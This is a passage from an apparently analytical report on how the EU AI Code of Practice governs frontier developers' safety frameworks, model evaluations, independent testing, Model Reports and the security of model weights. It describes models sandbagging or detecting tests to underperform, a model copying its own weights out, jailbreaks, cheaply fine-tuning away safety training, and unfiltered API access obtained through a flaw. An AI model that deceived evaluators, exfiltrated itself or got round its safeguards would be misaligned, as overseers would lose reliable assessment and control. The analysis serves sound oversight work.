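Something like this may have happened in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that the threats the standard was meant to address did not require that protection. For biological weapons, for example, it thought the model was more likely to be misused by many users who had got around the safeguards than to be stolen. Campos thought this might be part of the truth, but he noted that the change came shortly before the release of Claude Opus 4 and suspected that Anthropic was not ready to meet the old standard.

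Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy went further. The old policy committed the company to keeping its own models' risks acceptable whatever other developers did. The new one separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise that Anthropic will follow the recommendations if other developers do not. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will determine how fast AI development moves.

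In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on when making important decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. That is a reasonable defence of changing a voluntary policy, but a weaker one for a company that has told a regulator it will stop.

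Under the Code, a company that loosens a threshold has to explain the change in a changelog, send the AI Office the new text and justify its view that the risks are still acceptable. The changelog requirement adds little by itself, because Anthropic already published one voluntarily. The AI Office's ability to question the justification is a bigger difference, and the company can't dismiss those questions by saying its policy is an internal matter.

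The timing rules are less helpful. A company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before release, but the Code sets no waiting period for an update. A company could approve a looser threshold on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and send the AI Office the new text the following Monday. The AI Office would normally receive a report by Tuesday justifying the release, but it would have no time to object before the model came out.

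The state-of-the-art requirement is most effective when only one company loosens its threshold, because the AI Office can point to stricter competitors. If all the leading companies loosen theirs together, best practice declines too, and the AI Office would have to rely on outside research to show that something better was available.

A company can also keep its thresholds but change how it decides what risk is acceptable. When Google judges the remaining risk of misuse, it may consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a competitor has already released an equally capable model with few safeguards. Each company can be right about this, and the public can still end up with several dangerous models.

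The Code does not forbid this reasoning, but its text gives the AI Office grounds to resist it. The acceptance test concerns the risks "stemming from the model", not the additional risk compared with a competitor's model. The Code does let a company do less work on a model that is no riskier than a safe reference model, but only if the company knows enough about the reference model and has no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable. A competitor's poorly protected model is therefore unlikely to qualify.

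Some changes to a framework do not weaken it, and banning all changes would do harm. Anthropic (2026) reports that in its policy's first year it finished one round of tests three days late to improve their quality. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, because the short deadline led to rushed work. It also revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026, after finding it hard to define in measurable terms. Under the July version, AI that greatly speeds up research does not cross the threshold if other factors slow progress enough to keep its overall pace constant. It is debatable whether this revision clarifies the threshold or loosens it, and the AI Office should ask about such changes.

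To fine a company that had loosened a threshold, the Commission would still have to show a breach of Article 55. The company's earlier framework would be useful evidence, since it would contain the stricter threshold and explain why the company considered it necessary.

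## Assessing and reducing the risks of each model

A signatory must apply its framework to each model before releasing it. Suppose the developer from the earlier example, which trains a model with 200 billion parameters in April, plans to release the model through an API on 1 September. Before then it must identify the systemic risks the model poses, analyse them, add safeguards where needed and write a report for the AI Office.

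### Identifying the risks

The developer must assess four risks even if it thinks its model is harmless. Samwald and colleagues define them in Appendix 1.4 of the safety chapter:

| Risk | What the developer has to consider |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether the model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to develop or much more harmful |
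| Loss of control | Whether people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
| Cyber offence | Whether the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by automating the search for vulnerabilities |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether the model could enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

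Under Commitment 2, the developer must also look for other systemic risks and compile a list of them, drawing on five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must consider past incidents, what it knows about similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel. The Code's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy, concentration of power and harm to non-human welfare.

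Suppose the developer puts harm to mental health on its list because it expects other companies to build companion apps on its model. A popular app could easily harm enough people for the risk to count as systemic, but the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities. That is harder to show, because people also became attached to much weaker chatbots. If the developer finds that users' dependence grows with the model's memory and persuasive skill, it has a good reason to keep the risk on its list. A developer that wanted less work could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

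The same condition could exclude some of the Code's own examples, such as child sexual abuse material, which small image generators can produce. The choice of additional risks therefore depends heavily on the developer's judgement.

### From a scenario to an estimate

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how harm might occur. In one biological scenario, a person with some laboratory training might use the model to try to produce a known pathogen. Under Commitment 3, the developer gathers information that doesn't depend on its model, for example from scientific literature, incident databases and interviews with experts. From this it learns where such attempts usually fail, so it can test whether the model helps at those points. It must also do open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour nobody predicted.

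The developer then models the risk by tracing the steps from the model to the harm, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. Suppose its experts guess that 20 people a year would make a serious attempt, and that each would have a 0.1% chance of success without the model and a 1% chance with its full help. The safeguards stop some of these people from getting useful help, so their chance of success stays at 0.1%.

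| Situation | Expected successful attacks a year |
|---|---|
| No model | 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 |
| Model without safeguards | 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 |
| Safeguards stop 95% of attackers | 20 × (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 0.029 |
| Safeguards stop 80% of attackers | 20 × (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.001) = 0.056 |

The model adds 0.009 expected attacks a year with the better safeguards, or about one every 110 years, and 0.036 with the weaker ones, or about one every 28 years. The developer can test the model's abilities and safeguards in a laboratory, but it can't test the estimate of 20 attackers there.

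The Code accepts a qualitative score such as "moderate", or a matrix of probability and impact, in place of a calculation like this. But a calculation lets the AI Office see which guess matters most and ask about it.

The analysis continues after release. The developer collects information through methods such as user feedback, bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws), and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. If the developer runs its own chatbot on the model, it must monitor the model there too.

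### How good the tests must be

Appendix 3 sets the standard for tests in a full assessment, but not for the lighter tests between assessments. A test has internal validity if its result is accurate in the test setting. This requires, for instance, using enough questions and keeping them out of the training data. A test has external validity if its result is a good guide to what the model would do elsewhere. The test must also be reproducible, so that other researchers get consistent results under the same conditions.

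A multiple-choice quiz on laboratory methods can have high internal validity but low external validity, because a model that picks the right answer from a list may still be unable to guide a beginner through an experiment that keeps going wrong.

The developer must also use state-of-the-art "elicitation", techniques that draw out a model's full abilities. Testers can give the model tools, better prompts and more time to reason, or fine-tune it for the task. At a minimum, they must match the skill of the attackers in the scenario and the way customers are likely to use the model. If a model solves a hacking task in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that reported only the 10% figure would badly understate the danger.

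Elicitation must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by "sandbagging", or deliberately performing below its ability.

The people who run the tests must have technical skill, knowledge of the risk, and enough staff, computing power and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most risks and methods. The testers must also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's internal workings.

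### Independent evaluators

For each systemic risk, the developer must have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to its own staff, with the same standard of access, information and time. These evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and must reach their conclusions free from its control. The developer may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without their express permission.

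The developer can go without an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when, for the risk in question, the model is about as safe as a suitable reference model, or safer. The second is when the developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

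This second exception could become important. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a small number of specialised private evaluators and government agencies did most of this work in January 2026, and many of the private evaluators focused on particular risks. If dozens more companies have to hire evaluators, some may truthfully report that none were available.

Companies that use outside evaluators may not give them enough time. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which draws on public documents and a company survey, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported that the longest continuous access they gave an outside evaluator before releasing GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, respectively, was between two and three weeks. The institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind had allowed three to five weeks for the older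 Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Code's four weeks include preparation and analysis, which evaluators can partly do without the model, so shorter access isn't necessarily a departure from the Code, but it leaves little time to repeat a test that goes wrong.

OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators could ask it not to retain their data, but that this was not always technically possible before release. Under the Code, the developer needs the evaluator's permission to store the data, so an evaluator should not have to ask.

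It is less clear whether payment compromises an evaluator's independence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay evaluators and say that payment never depends on the findings. A fee for one project probably doesn't make an evaluator financially dependent on a developer, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would hardly be independent.

Most outside evaluators test a model through an external interface. In 2026, METR began "embedded assessments", in which evaluators get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. It carried out the first in March and another at OpenAI, with Redwood Research, in July and August, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The Code doesn't require this access, though it would help evaluators check a developer's account of its own tests.

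After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and to any available chains of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before it answers). It must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants. It may not retaliate against evaluators for what they publish if they follow its disclosure rules and the Code's other conditions. The disclosure rules can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing the findings would increase the risk.

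### Relief for similarly safe models

The developer may later release a smaller, cheaper version of its model. Repeating all this work would be wasteful if the new model can do nothing dangerous that the old one couldn't, so Appendix 2 lets the developer compare the new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time.

An earlier model can serve as the reference model if it has been through the full assessment, the developer judged its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report. A model that reached the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can also serve, even if it was never assessed under the Code. In both cases, the developer must know the reference model well enough to trust it.

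The smaller model qualifies if it meets three conditions. The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm. The model scores no higher than the reference model on state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer knows of nothing else about the model, such as weaker safeguards or new tools, that could materially increase the risk.

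The developer then needs no outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If the model qualifies on every risk, the developer also doesn't have to update its Model Report every six months or publish a summary of it. It still has to identify the model's risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison to the AI Office. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

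The Code also lets a developer disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. One such increase may be harmless, but a developer could release a series of models, each slightly more capable than the one before and compared only with that one. The last could be far more capable than the first without an outside evaluator ever having assessed it. The AI Office could prevent this by insisting that developers compare each model with the last one that had a complete assessment.

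### Safeguards that withstand attack

If a risk is too high, the developer must reduce it before going ahead. Commitment 5 gives examples of safety mitigations but doesn't prescribe any. The developer could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or give access only to customers the developer has vetted.

The safeguards the developer chooses must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and fine-tuning that removes its safety training. The more a decision relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test it. In the biological example, safeguards cut the model's contribution from 0.18 expected attacks a year to 0.009, so the case for release depends almost entirely on them, and it would not be enough to have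 a few staff try a few well-known jailbreaks.

Robustness also depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer that provides access through an API can monitor requests and improve a filter when someone gets around it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter or fine-tune away its refusals. The developer would then have to rely mainly on safeguards built into the model, such as removing dangerous data before training.

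Some companies pay outsiders to attack their safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to use a single jailbreak to make GPT-5.5 answer all five of the company's test questions on biological risks. xAI's programme excludes model behaviour, so it covers ordinary security bugs but not weaknesses in Grok's refusals.

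### The Model Report

By the day of release, the developer must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. Campos calls these reports "basically system cards", the public documents in which companies describe their models and safety tests. Model Reports must contain much more than most system cards do.

The central part of the model report is a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The developer must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, it might write that its assessment of biological risk assumes nobody has a universal jailbreak. If somebody then publishes one, the developer can't easily argue that nothing important has changed.

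The rest of the report contains the evidence. The developer describes every relevant evaluation, including how it drew out the model's abilities and how the scores compare with those of humans. It compares the risk when safeguards are in place (the third row of the biological table) with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities (the second row). It attaches any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. It must also describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

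#### Five random samples

For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office can use them to check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a faulty test. If a software fault spoiled 10% of the runs, five samples would have only a 41% chance of including a spoiled run, and the office would need 29 for a 95% chance. The office can ask for more samples, and the developer must then provide a sufficiently large number.

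#### The model specification

The developer must also explain how it intends the model to behave, including the principles the model should follow, how it should rank instructions, which topics it should refuse and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation). GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes that one model can run with several system prompts and that the Code does not specify which to provide. GovAI proposes including the prompts for all the developer's own products that use the model. It also calls for refusal rules precise enough to show, for instance, whether a ban on help with bomb-making still allows general information about bombs.

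#### Deadlines and updates

The developer may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. For a release on 1 September, the report would then be due by 22 September. The developer must still provide an interim report without delay, containing its justification and any developments that materially change the wider risk landscape. For up to three weeks, the office could have the developer's conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. Even a report delivered on time can arrive on the day of release, and the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply.

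The developer must update the report if it has reason to believe that the report's justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. If a new tool would materially change what the model can do, the developer must complete a new assessment and update the report before launching the tool. As with framework updates, it then has five business days to send the new version to the AI Office.

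For its most capable models, the developer must also update its report at least every six months, so the first update would be due by 1 March. It can skip an update if the model hasn't changed since the last report or if it will release a more capable one within a month. Leading companies often replace their best models within six months, so many updates will probably result from changes to a model rather than from this deadline.

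Measure 10.1 also requires the developer to keep more detailed records that the AI Office can request. These cover the model's architecture, integration into products, evaluations and safeguards, and the developer must retain them for at least ten years after release. It must also keep track of its key decisions and why it chose particular methods.

As with the framework, signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part by the time they deploy a new frontier model.

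### How published reports compare

Outsiders can't read the Model Reports, so researchers have compared the Code with companies' public documents. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected passages from the safety policies and model cards of over a dozen companies that matched measures in the Code's third draft. They did not judge whether the companies complied. Their method can show that a practice already exists somewhere in the industry, but not that any one company carries out all the measures.

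Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined three reports from spring 2025 in more depth. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed. They scored each chemical and biological benchmark against *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard with 28 criteria, or 23 when alternatives count once. For most benchmarks, two of the researchers scored the report separately, then all three settled disagreements. The companies had a chance to object.

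Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, but no report came close to meeting that many on any single benchmark. The study quotes two results for OpenAI, 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one benchmark and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19.

No report met any of the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues found no example questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete conditions that would prove a conclusion about the model's capabilities wrong. The Code requires similar information in a Model Report: random samples, a description of elicitation, and the conditions under which the justification would fail. The three reports came out before the final Code or within two weeks of it, so these gaps were not breaches. But they suggest that a company could not satisfy the Code just by sending the AI Office a system card from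 that period.

The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* covers newer models and more risks. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June on the flagship models of nine companies. The table shows which tests it found in the public documents of six of these companies.

| Model | Chemical and biological | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two scenarios |
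| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | Deception and sycophancy only | Same tests |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | None | None | None | None |

The institute found no assessments of these risks for the other three models, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

A panel of outside experts graded the companies on risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D- and the other four an F. The reviewers did not use fixed weights, and the grades also covered matters such as bug bounties, so the table is better evidence about the Code than the grades.

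Tests missing from a public document may still appear in the Model Report. OpenAI, xAI and Mistral are signatories, so they have committed to assessing manipulation for any model with systemic risk. The AI Office should be able to see quickly whether the companies ran these tests.

### Whether evaluations can support the decision

All this assumes that a developer can measure what it needs to know, and critics can reasonably object that the science of evaluation isn't ready. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test clearly has the ability to do it. Failure is weaker evidence, because the testers may have used the wrong prompt, the wrong tools or too few attempts. A developer that wants to release a model often has to rely on this weaker evidence.

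Small choices in a test can change its result. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting when asked to choose a single correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that the test's designers later used their recommended, harder format, in which a model must find every correct answer, and that o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format had apparently hidden an improvement.

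Tests also become less informative as models approach the maximum score. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the challenges in one set of hacking tests, and Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models had saturated nearly all tests of that type. On biology, Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping to make known weapons. The most direct evidence of real-world danger comes from human uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. The Future of Life Institute found no such trial for any of the nine flagship models, although Anthropic had run trials with an earlier model.

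The hardest problem is a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. More questions and runs don't help if the model deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, in all of them. Google DeepMind checked Gemini 3.1 Pro automatically for sandbagging in every risk area, and in two areas its staff also read transcripts for signs that the model had detected the test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging and strategic deception. These checks can catch clumsy deception but would miss a model that hid its abilities well.

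The Code's drafters anticipated much of this objection. Samwald and colleagues call finding the most effective safety methods "an evolving challenge" and invoke the precautionary principle for risks that can't be fully assessed with the available data. They count uncertainty against release through the safety margin and the rule for developers that can't find outside evaluators. The definition of deception explicitly includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the chairs also said they wanted the AI Office to issue continuing guidance as the science develops.

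A safety margin works well for noisy tests, because a developer can estimate from past results how much its tests usually underestimate a model's abilities. It works less well when a model deliberately underperforms, because nobody knows how large the error is. A model that scores 35% might be capable of 40% or 90%, and a margin wide enough to cover both would rule out almost any release. Fine-tuning the model on successful solutions may reveal some hidden abilities, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

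A developer can partly avoid the problem by assuming that its model has dangerous abilities. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would substantially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, so it treated the model as high-risk and based its case for release on the safeguards. Testers can check safeguards against misuse more easily than they can prove that an ability is absent, because a successful jailbreak is obvious. The approach is less useful for loss of control, because a model that hides its abilities in one test could also behave well while testers check its safeguards.

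## Protecting model weights from theft

The developer in the earlier example plans to sell access to its model through an API. Many of its safeguards, such as checking customers' identities, filtering requests and blocking accounts, depend on every request passing through its servers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere and avoid all these controls.

A model with 200 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. To run it, a thief also needs chips and a description of its architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights. The US research organisation RAND estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million.

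Training the model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection once someone has the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. In the earlier biological example, thieves who published the weights could permanently undo the safeguards' reduction in risk.

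### Security and safety

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act concerns security, which means keeping unauthorised people, such as someone using a stolen password, away from the model and the hardware it runs on. Safety concerns how the model behaves for people who do have access, so a jailbreak defeats a safety measure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that manipulating a model through prompts may make it behave unsafely for a while but doesn't give the attacker an unconstrained copy.

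Under Recital 115 of the Act, protection should take into account accidental leaks, unauthorised access and theft, among other things. The recital suggests securing algorithms and datasets as well as weights. Algorithms are harder to protect because, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains, know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation can pass some of it on.

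An attacker can also misuse a model without taking its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's API. The key gave them about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without filters that block biological requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

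Encrypting a model's weights does not prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the model's outputs. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies accused six China-based companies of using distillation to extract abilities from American models.

### What Commitment 6 requires

Under Commitment 6 of the Code, a signatory must keep the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft at an acceptable level. It first sets a Security Goal naming the attackers its measures are meant to stop. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors", and must take into account the current and expected capabilities of the signatory's models.

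Samwald and colleagues define insider threats to include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have got themselves hired, and accidental leaks. The definition also covers AI models, since a model might try to copy its own weights to another computer.

Appendix 4 lists objectives that the company must achieve and a default measure for each. The table gives some examples.

| Area | Objectives | Default measures |
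|---|---|---|
| General security | Keep intruders and malware out of the company's network | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, regular software updates |
| Storage and use of weights | Account for every copy and prevent unauthorised copying | A register of all devices that hold weights, encryption with at least 256-bit security, restricted entry to data centres |
| Access through software | Limit which people and programs can reach the weights | Access checks at least every six months, limits on the rate of output |
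| Insiders | Stop theft or sabotage by staff or models | Background checks, isolated environments for models, checks for tampering with training data |
| Assurance | Confirm that the protection works | Simulated attacks, bug bounties, outside security reviews |

The appendix's protections apply to "unreleased" weights, which should include those of a model sold through an API, since customers never receive them. The company needs outside reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate, and it makes that judgement itself.

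Limiting how fast a machine can send data slows theft because model weights are much larger than the text a model produces. A machine that generates 10,000 tokens a second for customers, at about four bytes per token, needs to send only 40 kilobytes a second. A thief could copy 400 gigabytes of weights in about five minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, but would need about 116 days if the developer capped the machine's output at 40 kilobytes a second. A thief who controlled 100 such machines could still do it in 28 hours, so the developer also needs to detect the intrusion. RAND found that some experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

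The company may replace a default measure with another that achieves the same objective, and must justify the change in its Model Report. For example, a developer that rents space in a data centre might be unable to inspect the building for intruders itself. It would still have to meet the objective of preventing physical access, but it could rely on the owner's inspections if it had a contractual right to check the records.

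The provider may also introduce security measures in stages as its model becomes more capable. Two days into a four-week training run, the model is probably not worth much to a thief, so full protection can wait. The provider still has to plan ahead, because it can turn on encryption quickly but can't rebuild a data centre in the last week of training.

### Models that are already matched or published

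A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would have little reason to steal it. The exemption applies even if the open model is unsafe, since criminals could use that model anyway.

A developer's model is exempt if it scores below an open model on every relevant test, but not if the two are equally capable, because the Code requires it to be "inferior". The Code doesn't explain how to compare models when results are mixed, so a company could argue that a model that is worse at writing and mathematics but much better at hacking is inferior on average. Exempting that model would defeat the purpose of protecting weights, since a thief would gain a dangerous ability that no public model offers. The Code's recitals call for interpreting its measures in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, so an exempt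 model should have to be inferior in every ability that matters for those risks.

A model can become exempt later, when another company publishes the weights of a better one. But the exemption applies only to the Code, and Article 55(1)(d) has no similar exemption. The developer would still have to provide an "adequate" level of protection under the Act, though it could reasonably argue that much less is now adequate.

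The commitment also ends when the weights become publicly available for download or the developer securely deletes them. A developer that decides to publish its weights must protect them until they are released. It must first judge the risks of an open release acceptable, and it keeps its documentation duties afterwards because the open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. If it withholds a more capable version, it must keep protecting that version, since the Code compares individual versions under this commitment.

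The Code doesn't specify who must make a model's weights available for the commitment to end, so it would apparently end even if a thief posted them online. Securing the remaining copies would achieve little by then, but the developer would still have to report the breach, normally within five days.

RAND cited leaks of models from Meta and Mistral, and judged that at least one of the two had been among the best models of its day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. These findings are consistent if the earlier cases count as leaks rather than thefts. Public records would also miss any secret thefts.

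### RAND's five security levels

A signatory must describe in its Model Report how far its security measures align with international standards or other guidance, and the Code gives RAND's report as an example. RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
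|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, basic access control |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers | Output limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
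| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and asked experts how feasible each was for different attackers. It then assigned protective measures to each security level. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are a useful summary of expert judgement, but nobody has tested whether the full set of SL4 measures stops state hackers.

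The Code doesn't require any particular RAND security level, but every Security Goal must name non-state outsiders and insiders, who are essentially the attackers in SL3. The default measures in Appendix 4 match SL3 less closely. Many, such as email filtering and software updates, belong to RAND's lower levels, while periodic tests of employees' integrity appear only at SL4. The appendix also doesn't include independent layers of security. A company could probably implement every measure on the list and still be unable to stop a well-organised criminal group, in which case it would not have met its Security Goal.

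### What companies promise and what they achieve

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers publicly promise to protect their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers "and eventually state-level actors". The developer based its measures on RAND's report, but the promise gives no date for protection against state-level actors.

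The best recent evidence about providers' actual security covers OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes a December 2026 Financial Times report that security assessments had put both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level. Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report.

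Anthropic's objection is fair, because outsiders can easily miss internal controls. But the company had already conceded part of the point in an August 2026 risk report. It described its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 as not good enough, and said that no frontier developer met the necessary standard. It treated sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who use previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards.

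Under the Code, a rating below SL3 would be more serious than a failure to reach SL4, even though most of the concern has been about China and other states. It would suggest that the companies can't reliably stop attackers their Security Goals must cover. Excluding sophisticated insiders is also hard to reconcile with a definition that includes senior managers and industrial spies. Neither point proves a breach, because RAND's measures are only guidance and the Security Goal that Anthropic gives the AI Office may be broader than the scope of its public risk report. The AI Office can compare the two, and signatories must attach any available outside security reviews to their Model Reports, as far as confidentiality allows.

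### Whether the Code should require protection against states

Read literally, the Code may already require companies to protect model weights from state hackers. The Security Goal must include "other expected threat actors", and a company with one of the world's most capable models can hardly claim not to expect state hackers. But a company can't honestly promise to stop all of them. In 2024, RAND considered SL5, its highest security level, "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

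A workable reading would separate a state's routine operations from its top priorities. RAND's SL4 covers operations that leading states can carry out more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the few they prioritise most. The AI Office could reasonably expect the strongest developers to work towards SL4 now and to explain what they would do if a state made their model a top priority.

Critics want security well above the current level. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, as saying that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The case for this is strongest for models that can automate AI research, because a state that stole one could use it to build better models. It is weaker for models that could help make biological weapons, since a state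 with a large weapons programme gains less from a stolen model than a small group would. Such a state could still use the model for cyberattacks on Europe, or lose control of its copy.

RAND expects SL4 to require considerable sacrifices in productivity and convenience, and some data centres may need a different design. Some of its experts thought weights could not be secure unless a company limited access to a few dozen people at most. Others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

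SL5 would change how companies train and sell models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for resisting an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Companies would keep the weights in isolated enclaves, each inside a single facility, on a network with no outside connection. They would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Training one model across several sites might become infeasible. Selling access through an API is also difficult because customers' requests must reach the weights. RAND thought this problem needed more research.

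Some of these measures take years to prepare. AI chips still lack some of the necessary protections, and chipmakers need to know what to build well before production. The draft comes from a task force that includes security staff from leading AI companies. Its goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. These lead times weaken the argument for waiting until a model is dangerous enough to need SL5. The Code's staging rule allows a company to delay a measure, but a company that also delays preparing for it may lack adequate security when it needs it.

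A uniform SL4 or SL5 minimum would be hard to justify because it would also bind companies whose models are just above the compute threshold and well behind the leaders. A higher minimum for the few strongest models makes more sense. The AI Office could start by asking the developers of those models for plans with target dates, without waiting for a revision of the Code. But it could not supply everything the plans would need. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and Rosen wants the US government to share classified threat assessments. Most leading developers are American, so that help would have to come mainly from the US government.

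## Serious incidents and the duty to report them

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act may require a provider to tell the AI Office when its safeguards or security fail. The duty covers "serious incidents", which the provider must report "without undue delay", but the article sets no deadline in days. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted such duties for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

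### What counts as serious

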